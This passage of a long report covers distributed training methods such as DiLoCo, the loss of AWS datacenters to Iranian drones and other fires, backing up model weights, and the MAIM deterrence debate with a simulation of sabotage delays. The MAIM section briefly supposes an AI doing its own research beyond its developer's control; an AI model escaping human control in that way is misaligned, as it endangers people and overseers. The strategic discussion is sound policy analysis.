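| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 16 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 69% |
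| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 16 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 90% |

The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging copies that have diverged too far can harm the model. The harm was small in the original tests, which measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). A model with 150 million parameters, trained on eight groups of chips that exchanged every 500 steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. But the largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as K3.

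### Training during the exchange

In the original DiLoCo, the chips still have to wait during each exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that wait by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The clusters keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. With this method, the clusters in the example could train almost continuously with about 11 gigabits per second of bandwidth, if they sent data at a steady rate.

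Douillard and colleagues also found no loss of quality from rounding the differences to 4 bits. They simulated how much bandwidth would let clusters spend 95% of their time computing. Models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters all needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300. The required bandwidth barely grows with model size because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send the differences.

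All clusters still had to keep pace with one another, so a slow or broken one delayed the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that failed exchanges can make training unstable, and proposes approximate exchanges that mostly don't interrupt training.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest version, in which the clusters never wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment at a time from whichever clusters are ready. It gives more weight to clusters that have processed more text, then sends out the updated fragment.

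The syncer waits briefly for late clusters. In a test with two generations of Google's chips running at different speeds, waiting for all eight clusters kept the hardware busy only 84% of the time. Going ahead as soon as one cluster was ready raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the hardware busy 100% of the time.

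If a cluster fails, the others keep training. When it returns, it copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy cluster, which continues training in the meantime. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight clusters, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can drop broken machines. The resulting models scored about the same.

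### Each cluster needs the whole model

DiLoCo reduces communication but not memory. Each cluster has to hold all the weights and the optimizer's state, plus a copy of the starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum. At 4 bytes per number, this takes 20 bytes per parameter instead of the usual 12, or 56 TB for a model with K3's parameter count. The starting weights and outer momentum account for 22 TB, which a cluster can keep in ordinary memory most of the time. The other 34 TB would fill the memory of about 420 H100s or 120 B300s, before counting any working memory.

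A datacenter that has lost most of its chips could still meet this requirement, but someone with a few gaming GPUs couldn't. Some groups therefore divide the model itself between machines, usually by layers, as when running one copy across many sites. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis, which works on this approach, compressed the data sent between layers up to 100-fold. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers' computers.

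Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across clusters. Most of the work is generating practice answers, which requires only the model's weights. Sites can do this with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Sending each site a new 1.56 TB copy of K3 takes about 2 minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

### What groups have actually trained

The table covers the best-known projects. Some of them tested the training method without spreading the machines over distant sites.

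| Run | Model and data | Participants | Distant sites? | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 approved groups, 112 H100s | Yes | Level with a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same period |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | Over 800 machines or groups writing answers | Mostly | No comparison with a centralized model found |
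| INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | Post-training only | One cluster | No | Not a test of distributed training |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research's Psyche network, 2025) | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | Yes | Near guessing on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI's Templar network, 2026) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with at least 8 B200s, up to 20 groups at a time | Yes | Similar to a large model from 2023 |
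| Streaming DiLoCo (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Up to 4 billion parameters | Two groups of chips | No, simulated links | Similar to ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality tests (Google DeepMind, 2026) | Up to 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | Eight groups of chips | No | Similar to ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, speed test (Google DeepMind, 2026) | 12 billion parameters | Eight clusters in four US regions | Yes | Only speed reported |

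INTELLECT-1 trained for 100 steps at a time, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 or 8 minutes exchanging 8-bit differences. Epoch AI rates its ability as similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba released around the same time. The two models took similar amounts of computing to train, though INTELLECT-1 has almost seven times as many parameters, so it is larger to store and slower to run.

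Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested Consilience alongside their own competing model in *Covenant-72B*. Consilience scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing, while LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained in 2023 with less than a third of the computing, scored 41.7. Consilience used an optimizer called DeMo, which sends only the most important part of each update. From, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of DeMo in *DeToNATION* and got about the same error as when sending full updates, so the data or training settings may have been more to blame for Consilience's low score than the optimizer.

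Covenant-72B is the strongest of the models trained over the internet. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly more than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6, after training on about half as much text. But LLaMA-2-70B is from 2023, and by 2026 much smaller models could reach that level. Covenant-72B was therefore far behind the centralized models of its time, though much of the difference probably comes from its data and the small amount of compute used to train it rather than from the distance between the machines.

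### How Covenant-72B saved bandwidth

Covenant's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, or about 2 GB for the whole model, 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Each participant added the values it had left out to its next update, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

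This correction may explain why so few bits were enough. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues rounded every value to 2 bits without such a correction, the model's error rose by 32%, compared with 0.09% at 4 bits. With Covenant's compression, an update for a model of K3's size would be 77 GB, which would take about 6 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. Nobody knows whether a model that large would train well with this compression.

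Lidin and colleagues report that each 20 minutes of training was followed by a 70-second exchange, assuming download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second. This seems too fast, because with 20 participants, each has to download about 37 GB from the others, which would take 10 minutes at that speed. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than to each group of eight. If the exchanges really took 10 minutes, the chips would have trained for two-thirds of the time instead of the reported 94.5%.

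Because anyone could join, the project also had to guard against useless or malicious contributions. A checking program applied some of the updates to the model and measured whether the model's error fell, both on the data assigned to the participant and on other data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the program accepted those from 16.9 of them. A company that trains on its own machines can skip these checks.

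These participants had more resources than most hobbyists, since a server with eight B200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But twenty groups of eight come to only 160 B200s, less than a third of the number planned for A.X K2.

### How far training over the internet can scale

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, but that projects that train this way will struggle to gather enough chips. As of late 2025, these projects' largest runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. The compute they use has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates held, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

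Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last that long, and uses two older projects to estimate the limits. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In 100 days, a network that fast could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for their computing, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

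Both comparisons favor the AI projects. Folding@home could use ordinary home computers, while training a large model takes fast chips with a lot of memory. People with such chips can usually rent them out, so a training project would have to pay them at least as much. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Splitting a training run across more groups of machines may also make the resulting model worse. Using results from Charles and colleagues (2025), Epoch AI estimates that splitting training across eight groups instead of one does as much harm as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of 6. In later tests by Google, a 9-billion-parameter model trained across eight clusters did about as well as one trained the ordinary way, scoring 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks,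 compared with 67.8 and 56.2.

The number of chips limits how much pooling clusters helps a recovering developer. The surviving cluster of 1,024 B300s from the earlier examples would need four months for a training run of V4-Pro's size. Eight such clusters could do it in 15 days, or 23 days if pooling made the run take 1.5 times as long. A run of Grok 4's size would still take the eight clusters two to three years.

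### One company with several large campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers over the internet from training by a large company across several of its own clusters. A major developer that has lost a site is much closer to the second case. It has tens of thousands of chips at each remaining campus, controls all of them, and can connect them with its own optical fiber.

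The difficulty of finding enough power already gives companies a reason to spread training across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacenter buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to link large AI datacenters in different regions for training.

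With enough fiber, these companies don't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters and exchange full gradients at every step, about every 5 seconds. Each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds at 6 million gigabits per second, including only 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel.

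Even if the clusters had to pause computing while they sent data, the exchanges would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion or more needed to build the datacenters without the chips. This is a paper design, and the largest real test it cites used a model about 200 times smaller.

The two clusters in the earlier example would need far less. With the equipment that Epoch AI assumes, one pair of fibers carries about 51,000 gigabits per second. A 5.6 TB gradient would take 0.9 seconds to send, so ordinary training would be about 9% slower than at a single site. This assumes the fiber is already in place. Burying a new line costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and the owner may need permits from several states.

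A company without such a line could use DiLoCo over its existing internet connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google speed test in which eight clusters across the United States trained a model over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The clusters trained about as fast as they would have in one datacenter, and more than 20 times faster than they would have with ordinary exchanges. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would arrange for more bandwidth. But a company that has just lost a datacenter may have to use the connections it already has.

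Two clusters training a model of K3's size would need a connection of about 2.3 gigabits per second if they exchanged 4-bit differences every 500 steps. The method also suits a company that must build a replacement from whatever chips it can find, because clusters can be of different types and join partway through. In tests on a small model, quadrupling the number of clusters for part of the run cut the estimated training time by 38%. Ordinary data parallelism cut it by only 20%, because the whole run had to stop while new machines received the weights.

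Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power, because long-distance links add engineering work and more ways for a run to fail. But a run spread over several campuses is much less vulnerable to losing one, because each campus already holds a nearly current copy of the weights and optimizer state. The developer therefore doesn't depend on a separate off-site backup.

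Suppose a developer spreads a 90-day run over three equal campuses and loses one on day 45. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other two could continue almost immediately if the syncer or a recent copy of it was outside the lost campus. The remaining work would take 67 or 68 days instead of 45, so the model would be about three weeks late.

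## What was lost when datacenters were bombed or burned?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states with drones and missiles. Over the next two days, Iranian drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and storage.

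AWS's public status log begins on the afternoon of March 1, local time, after "objects" struck a datacenter in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE site and the Bahrain site also lost power, and AWS logged the two failures within minutes of each other. According to The Stack, Amazon first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

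### Why the built-in backups failed

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes these zones as physically separate datacenters in one area that back one another up if a fire or power failure hits one. The UAE region has three zones. A customer who runs the same application in two zones can usually keep it running if one zone fails.

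This works well against accidents, which rarely hit two zones at once. But a region's zones are typically within about 100 kilometers of one another, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, so a single military campaign can easily reach several.

Amazon designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the complete loss of one zone. A storage service can do this without keeping three full copies of each file. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 5 and 3. The first zone stores the 5, the second stores the 3, and the third stores their sum, 8. If the first zone burns down, subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. If the first two both burn down, the 8 alone isn't enough to recover either number.

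Amazon's real system is more complicated, but it had the same weakness. S3 kept working normally after the first UAE zone went down. When the second failed, customers had trouble saving and retrieving files. Many other services depend on S3 and on DynamoDB, a database service that also failed, so the problems spread to other services, including the control panel that customers needed to move their data elsewhere.

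K3 would take up 0.78 TB in each zone, or 2.34 TB in total, if it were stored in the same way as the numbers in the example. A model's owner could easily do better by keeping a full copy in every zone. That would take 4.68 TB, and any one of the three copies would be enough to restore the model.

The third UAE zone was still running, but customers couldn't start new servers there. Before the second failure, Amazon had warned that extra demand in the remaining zones was causing delays and that some types of server might be unavailable. In the first hours, it had also advised customers to move to another zone in the same region. Anyone who chose the second zone had to move again the next day.

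### Damage and repairs

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Centrum.cz cites an internal Amazon document, obtained by Business Insider, that describes significant structural damage at one Dubai site. It lists 14 server racks as out of service and five more as affected. Water had entered the building, and the cooling had failed.

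Nineteen racks is a small number for a large datacenter, so most of the servers may have survived the impact, but they still couldn't run without power, cooling and a safe building. Nineteen racks would matter more at an AI site, because that many of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks hold 1,368 accelerators, more than the surviving cluster of 1,024 in the earlier examples.

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew quickly:

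| Date in 2026 | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery of the first UAE zone is several hours away |
| March 2 | Recovery in both countries will take at least a day |
| March 3 | Recovery will be prolonged because of the physical damage |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
| September 15 | Some data is beyond recovery, and no date is set for restoring service |

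Repair crews were also working in a war zone. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reports that drones disrupted the Bahrain region for a second time on March 24. In April, damage to a second zone took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a later cruise missile attack on the Bahrain site. Iranian state media claimed that the missiles had "destroyed" it, but a claim from one side in a war is weak evidence of how bad the damage was.

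On November 18, more than eight months after the first strike, both regions still appeared as major outages on Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies Amazon's status feed. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Software fixes were much faster than repairs. By March 3, customers in the UAE could save new files to S3 and read them back, but many older files were still unavailable because they depended on the damaged buildings. By contrast, an AI developer with a copy of its weights abroad could restore its most important files within hours, but it would need more accelerators to serve its customers.

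### Who lost data

On September 15, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in the first UAE zone hit or only in the Bahrain region. It is still working on the other two UAE zones. Markovic (2026) notes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon's redundancy could withstand.

Most customers had moved in time. Amazon started urging those in Bahrain to leave after the first zone there failed in March, and the region didn't go offline until April. In the UAE, only about 17 hours passed between the two failures, but a 10-gigabit link can send about 77 TB in that time. That is nearly 50 times the size of K3's files and about twice the size of a full checkpoint for a model that large. Customers with data in the first zone had no such warning, so only copies they had already made elsewhere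 could help them.

The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. Several large banks in the UAE also had outages. Christian points out that some banks, hospitals and government agencies couldn't simply do what Careem did, because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. Such laws normally don't restrict published model weights, but a hospital that trained a model on patient records might have to keep the model in the country too.

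In its log, Amazon also listed its key management and backup services as disrupted in both regions. There is no sign in the log that a customer lost an encryption key. Losing one would have made any backups encrypted with it useless, even those stored in other countries.

### AI services and models

The strikes took away some capacity to run AI. The log lists disruptions in both regions to Bedrock, which gives customers access to ready-made AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to train and run their own.

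There seems to be no report of anyone losing an AI model. For the major commercial models, this is good evidence that none was lost, because their owners keep copies in many places and customers would notice if a model disappeared everywhere. It is much weaker evidence for small private models. If a bank had adapted an open model to its own records and stored the result only in Bahrain, it would have lost that version and had little reason to announce the loss.

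Customers who only needed a standard model could use one in another region with little loss of speed. Frankfurt is about 4,800 kilometers from Dubai, so a signal takes at least 24 milliseconds each way through optical fiber, a small delay for an answer that takes several seconds to write. Finding available accelerators may be harder. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce capacity for running AI models is. His business benefits when Amazon builds more datacenters, but his claim is consistent with Amazon's own warnings about shortages in the remaining UAE zones.

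### The Daejeon fire

The clearest case of a single building holding the only copy of important data is from South Korea. On September 26, 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the national government. Press reports said that 647 systems went offline, including 96 that the fire damaged directly. Officials later raised the total to 709. Two weeks after the fire, fewer than a third were working again.

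The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a system where civil servants stored their work files. In the first days after the fire, the press reported that it held 858 TB and had no outside backup because it was too big. That early figure may not be exact. The government also kept official documents in a separate system, so the permanent loss was mostly drafts and other working files.

At 858 TB, G-Drive was about 550 times the size of K3's files. The government could still have backed it up, because that much data fits on 43 hard drives of 20 TB each, and a 10-gigabit link could send it all in about eight days. After that, the government would only have had to send the changes.

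An AI developer could make the same mistake with its checkpoints. A full checkpoint for a model of K3's size is 28 to 39 TB, so 22 to 30 of them would take up as much space as G-Drive did. A developer that kept them all might also decide that the archive was too big to copy, but it would need only the newest checkpoint to resume training.

### The Strasbourg fire

In March 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVH destroyed one of its four datacenters in Strasbourg and damaged another. The company had to shut down the other two. The datacenters were in separate buildings but on the same site, so one fire interrupted all four.

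Customers who had no backup lost data, as in the later cases. But some customers who had paid OVH for backups lost their backups too, because OVH had stored them in the building that burned down. In 2023, a French court ordered the company to compensate one of these customers.

A lab that relies on a cloud company for its backups could have the same problem. Its records might list two copies of the weights under different names when both are on disks in the same building. To rule this out, the lab would have to ask where the disks are and try restoring the model from the second copy.

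### How far this applies to frontier AI

These cases show that data with no copy elsewhere can be lost permanently, even when a very experienced company runs the site. They can't show how well a model's copies would survive a deliberate effort to find and destroy them all, because none of these sites was a frontier training campus and nobody was trying to eliminate a model. The Revolutionary Guard said it was punishing Amazon, and the two fires were accidents. The attackers in the Gulf had no apparent reason to look for backups in other countries.

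Amazon also had far more spare capacity than most AI developers would have. Sentivel's page shows 23 other AWS regions, all operating. Haranas reports that AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when Bahrain was offline and the UAE region couldn't run reliably. Because these outages didn't obviously reduce Amazon's revenue, they are a poor model for the loss of a campus with half of a developer's accelerators. That developer would have fewer places to move its work, even if all its files survived.

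The repair times are probably a better guide, since an AI campus also depends on power, cooling and a safe building, but they cover only a few cases. Repeated attacks caused part of the long delay in the Gulf, so a developer in a peaceful country might rebuild faster after a fire. Rebuilding might also take longer if the accelerators burned and new ones were in short supply.

### Threats to AI campuses in the Gulf

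Iran has since threatened companies that are more central to AI. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late March the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 potential targets, including large US technology companies and G42, an AI company in the UAE. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. No attack on a frontier training campus has been reported.

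G42 is leading the construction of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of it but still hadn't signed a lease in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. EnterpriseAM reports no broad work stoppages at the Gulf's major AI projects, which it puts at more than $100 billion, although insurance has become much more expensive.

To protect its datacenters, the UAE is considering building them underground, which would make them more expensive, and installing drone defenses nearby. It may also replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country, though the plan isn't final.

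Developers could still train large models across the sites if the fiber between them were fast enough, and one fire or drone would disable less of the hardware. But the whole country would still be within range of Iranian missiles, and AWS lost two separate UAE sites in less than a day. Developers that use the campus would therefore still need copies of their weights and checkpoints outside the Gulf, along with accelerators to run them.

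## How long would destroying datacenters delay AI development?

Iran attacked Amazon's datacenters as a reprisal, apparently not to slow AI development. Some strategists expect governments to attack or sabotage AI projects for that purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence (AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) alone. They want to turn that prospect into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

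### The argument for MAIM

In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend five main premises:

1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate every other country, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use that power.
3. The likeliest way to get there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. This could turn a small lead into a huge one. The developer could also lose control of the result, which would endanger other countries too.
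4. Rival governments will understand the danger and have time to react, because a recursion would probably take months or years.
5. AI projects are easy to sabotage. They need enormous datacenters, most have weak security, and the supply of chips is fragile.

If this is right, states will threaten to disable rivals' AI projects. The threats could range from covert interference with training to open attacks on datacenters. A government that takes such a threat seriously will hold back its own project.

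In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely it is that China would sabotage American AI development and the US would back down. For simplicity, he assumes that the US is ahead and China is the one making threats. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the US had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, much lower than any of the individual estimates, which are one analyst's judgments.

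### Why backups don't settle the matter

MAIM is meant to stop a developer from completing its next model, so the objection that developers can back up finished models has little bearing on whether MAIM would work.

Backups can limit the delay from tampering with a training run. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Losing the chips would cause a much longer delay. Suppose a developer loses 100,000 H100s on day 100 of a 145-day run and resumes from a perfect backup on a surviving cluster of 1,024 B300s. The last 45 days of work would take more than five years.

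Backups would matter more if AI models did most of the research themselves. Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a line worth enforcing. By the earlier estimate, 1,024 B300s could run about 6,000 coding agents using K3. K3 can't do AI research on its own, but if a future model of similar size could, a backup and a small surviving cluster would be enough to run that many agents. Running them would leave few chips for experiments, so their research would still be slower than before.

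### How concentrated the hardware is

Companies have been putting most of their new AI chips into ever larger clusters. Extrapolations from Epoch AI's data suggest that a few dozen sites could hold most of a country's AI computing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that intelligence services have targeted communications and data infrastructure for decades, but that concentrating so much value in a single facility is new.

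Computing is also concentrated in certain countries. One estimate drawing on Epoch AI's chip sales data puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 14%, far below that of the United States. China would therefore have to destroy many more sites than the United States would to inflict the same proportional loss, and its armed forces are less able to operate far from home.

Chip production is even more concentrated. A few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips, and much of the most advanced capacity is in Taiwan. An owner who loses chips in a datacenter fire can buy replacements by outbidding other customers, but if chip production stopped, everyone would be competing for the chips that already exist.

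### A simulation of the delay

A 2026 simulation estimates how much attacks on AI hardware would delay AI development in the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

The simulation sets a target, such as the effective compute needed for superintelligence, and calculates when each country would reach it without an attack. This baseline combines a forecast of the world's AI chips, each country's share, and a model of software progress in which more compute speeds up research. The simulation then removes some of the hardware and recalculates the dates.

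| What the attack removes | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of a country's AI computing, once | Very little delay |
| Chip production only | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
| Existing computing and chip production | A similar maximum, but the attack remains effective for longer |
| Existing computing, chip production and 90% of new computing every month | The longest delay |

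In all these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays AI development by at most about three years. The simulation's rough estimate for attacks in general is one to five years.

Destroying 90% of a country's AI computing would matter little because the stock of chips is growing so fast that most of the chips that will exist in a few years haven't been made yet. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and plans to triple that every year, reaching 300 after one year. If an attack destroys 90 of the 100 units and the country still adds the planned 200, it has 210 after a year and reaches 300 about three months late.

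| What is lost | Units after one year | Delay in reaching 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | None |
| 90% of existing chips | 210 | 3 months |
| 90% of new production | 120 | 21 months |
| Both | 30 | 25 months |
| Both, and 90% of the chips that still arrive | 12 | 50 months |

The example assumes that chip production stays down the whole time, and it ignores improvements in algorithms. It still shows why losing the supply of chips delays a country more than losing its installed chips, as long as most of the country's growth is still ahead. A country close to the goal already has most of the chips it needs, so cutting off the supply has much less effect.

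An early attack on chip production would cause the most delay, but a government considering one would have little evidence yet that anyone was close to superintelligence. By the time the evidence was convincing, the government would have to destroy the datacenters instead.

### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, the government could give most of the surviving chips to the leading developer. The simulation assumes that this developer would get 90% of them and stop serving customers. It also assumes that serving customers would otherwise take up 37% of the developer's best hardware at first.

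Suppose the leading developer has 25 of every 100 AI chips in the country and uses 63% of them, about 16 chips, for development. If an attack destroys 80 of the 100 chips and the government gives the developer 90% of the remaining 20, it has 18 chips for development, slightly more than before the attack. If the attack destroys 90 chips instead, the developer has only nine.

In the simulation, pooling nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on datacenters and chip production. An attack on chip production alone can even speed up the leading project, if it alarms the government enough to take over the country's chips. The takeover would hurt the rest of the economy, because other companies would lose their hardware and customers would lose their AI services. The chips would be spread over many sites, but the developer could still train on them together if the sites were well connected.

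Better algorithms also make up for lost hardware. If they cut the computing needed by a factor of 3 each year, they offset a 90% loss in about two years without any new chips. At a factor of 10 this takes one year, and at a factor of 60, less than seven months. But algorithmic progress would probably be slower than before the attack, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### How much to trust the estimate

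The result depends heavily on assuming an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and algorithms improve faster and faster. Without one, better algorithms would take longer to compensate for lost chips, and even a late attack could delay AI development by more than three years. But the attacker would also have less to fear, because its rival couldn't get far ahead so suddenly.

Simulations of this kind can also underestimate the delay if they assume a new algorithm improves all earlier training. The developer benefits only after training a model with the new algorithm, which takes ten times as long with a tenth of the chips.

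The simulation also assumes that the defender keeps building at full pace and spends whatever that takes. Private investors and insurers might pull out after a major attack, although a government that considered AI vital could replace their money. Even with enough money, construction can be slow. Brookings reports that getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, and that equipment and skilled workers can be in short supply. Some counties have temporarily banned new datacenters.

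Builders mostly kept building after the attacks in the Gulf, which is some evidence that they wouldn't give up easily. But those attacks damaged three ordinary cloud datacenters, while the simulation covers the loss of most of a country's AI hardware. For a country that hesitated to rebuild, an estimated delay of one to five years would probably be too low.

An attacker also might not benefit from the whole delay. A country that had just lost its datacenters would have good reason to move its AI project into hidden, protected sites under military control and to prioritize weapons over safety research. An attacker that wanted time to make AI safer might get it but lose the other country's cooperation.

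### Knowing when to attack

MIRI compares MAIM with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that the biggest problem is the red line, the point at which a state would carry out its threat. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work could grow gradually until humans were no longer needed, so a rival might never see an obvious moment to act.

Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model's abilities can improve after training as people give it better tools. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because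 a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that the US might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly which attacks would qualify, but no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. States could also make their limits clearer through talks or by using small acts of sabotage as warnings.

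The comparison with the power grid is imperfect. A national blackout is sudden and everyone would notice it, and no country needs to cause one to remain competitive. AI research advances in small steps, each of which can be commercially useful. A vague line is probably enough to deter a blatant race to superintelligence, but not to stop a company from automating a little more of its research every month.

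### Whether a delay is enough to deter

Several RAND researchers doubt that states could carry out the threat at all. Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the objection in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

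The simulation's estimate is lower, at several dozen targets, but it counts a site with many buildings as one target. By either count, the attack would be far too large to pass as a limited warning. A government that could stop its rival by disabling one or two sites might hope to avoid a wider war, but it could hardly expect to if it had to attack dozens of targets inside a nuclear-armed country.

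MIRI also considers sabotage without open war and expects it to slow AI development but not stop it. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. The games are weak evidence because there were few of them and people had to guess how well sabotage would work, but their results agree with the simulation.

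A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for world domination. The RAND researchers add that a country would lose its AI program whether it gave in to the threat or was attacked, so it may decide to risk the attack. MIRI concludes that the attacker would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Deterrence would then depend on punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

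Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the rival would have to spend time and money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They intend MAIM to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states can set up a more stable system with inspections.

The simulation supports this modest goal better than a permanent stalemate. A delay of one to five years might be enough to negotiate a system of inspections, if both sides were still willing to talk. But the first attack would probably cause the longest delay, because the defender would spread out and protect its hardware before the next one.

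### Whether the threat makes war more likely

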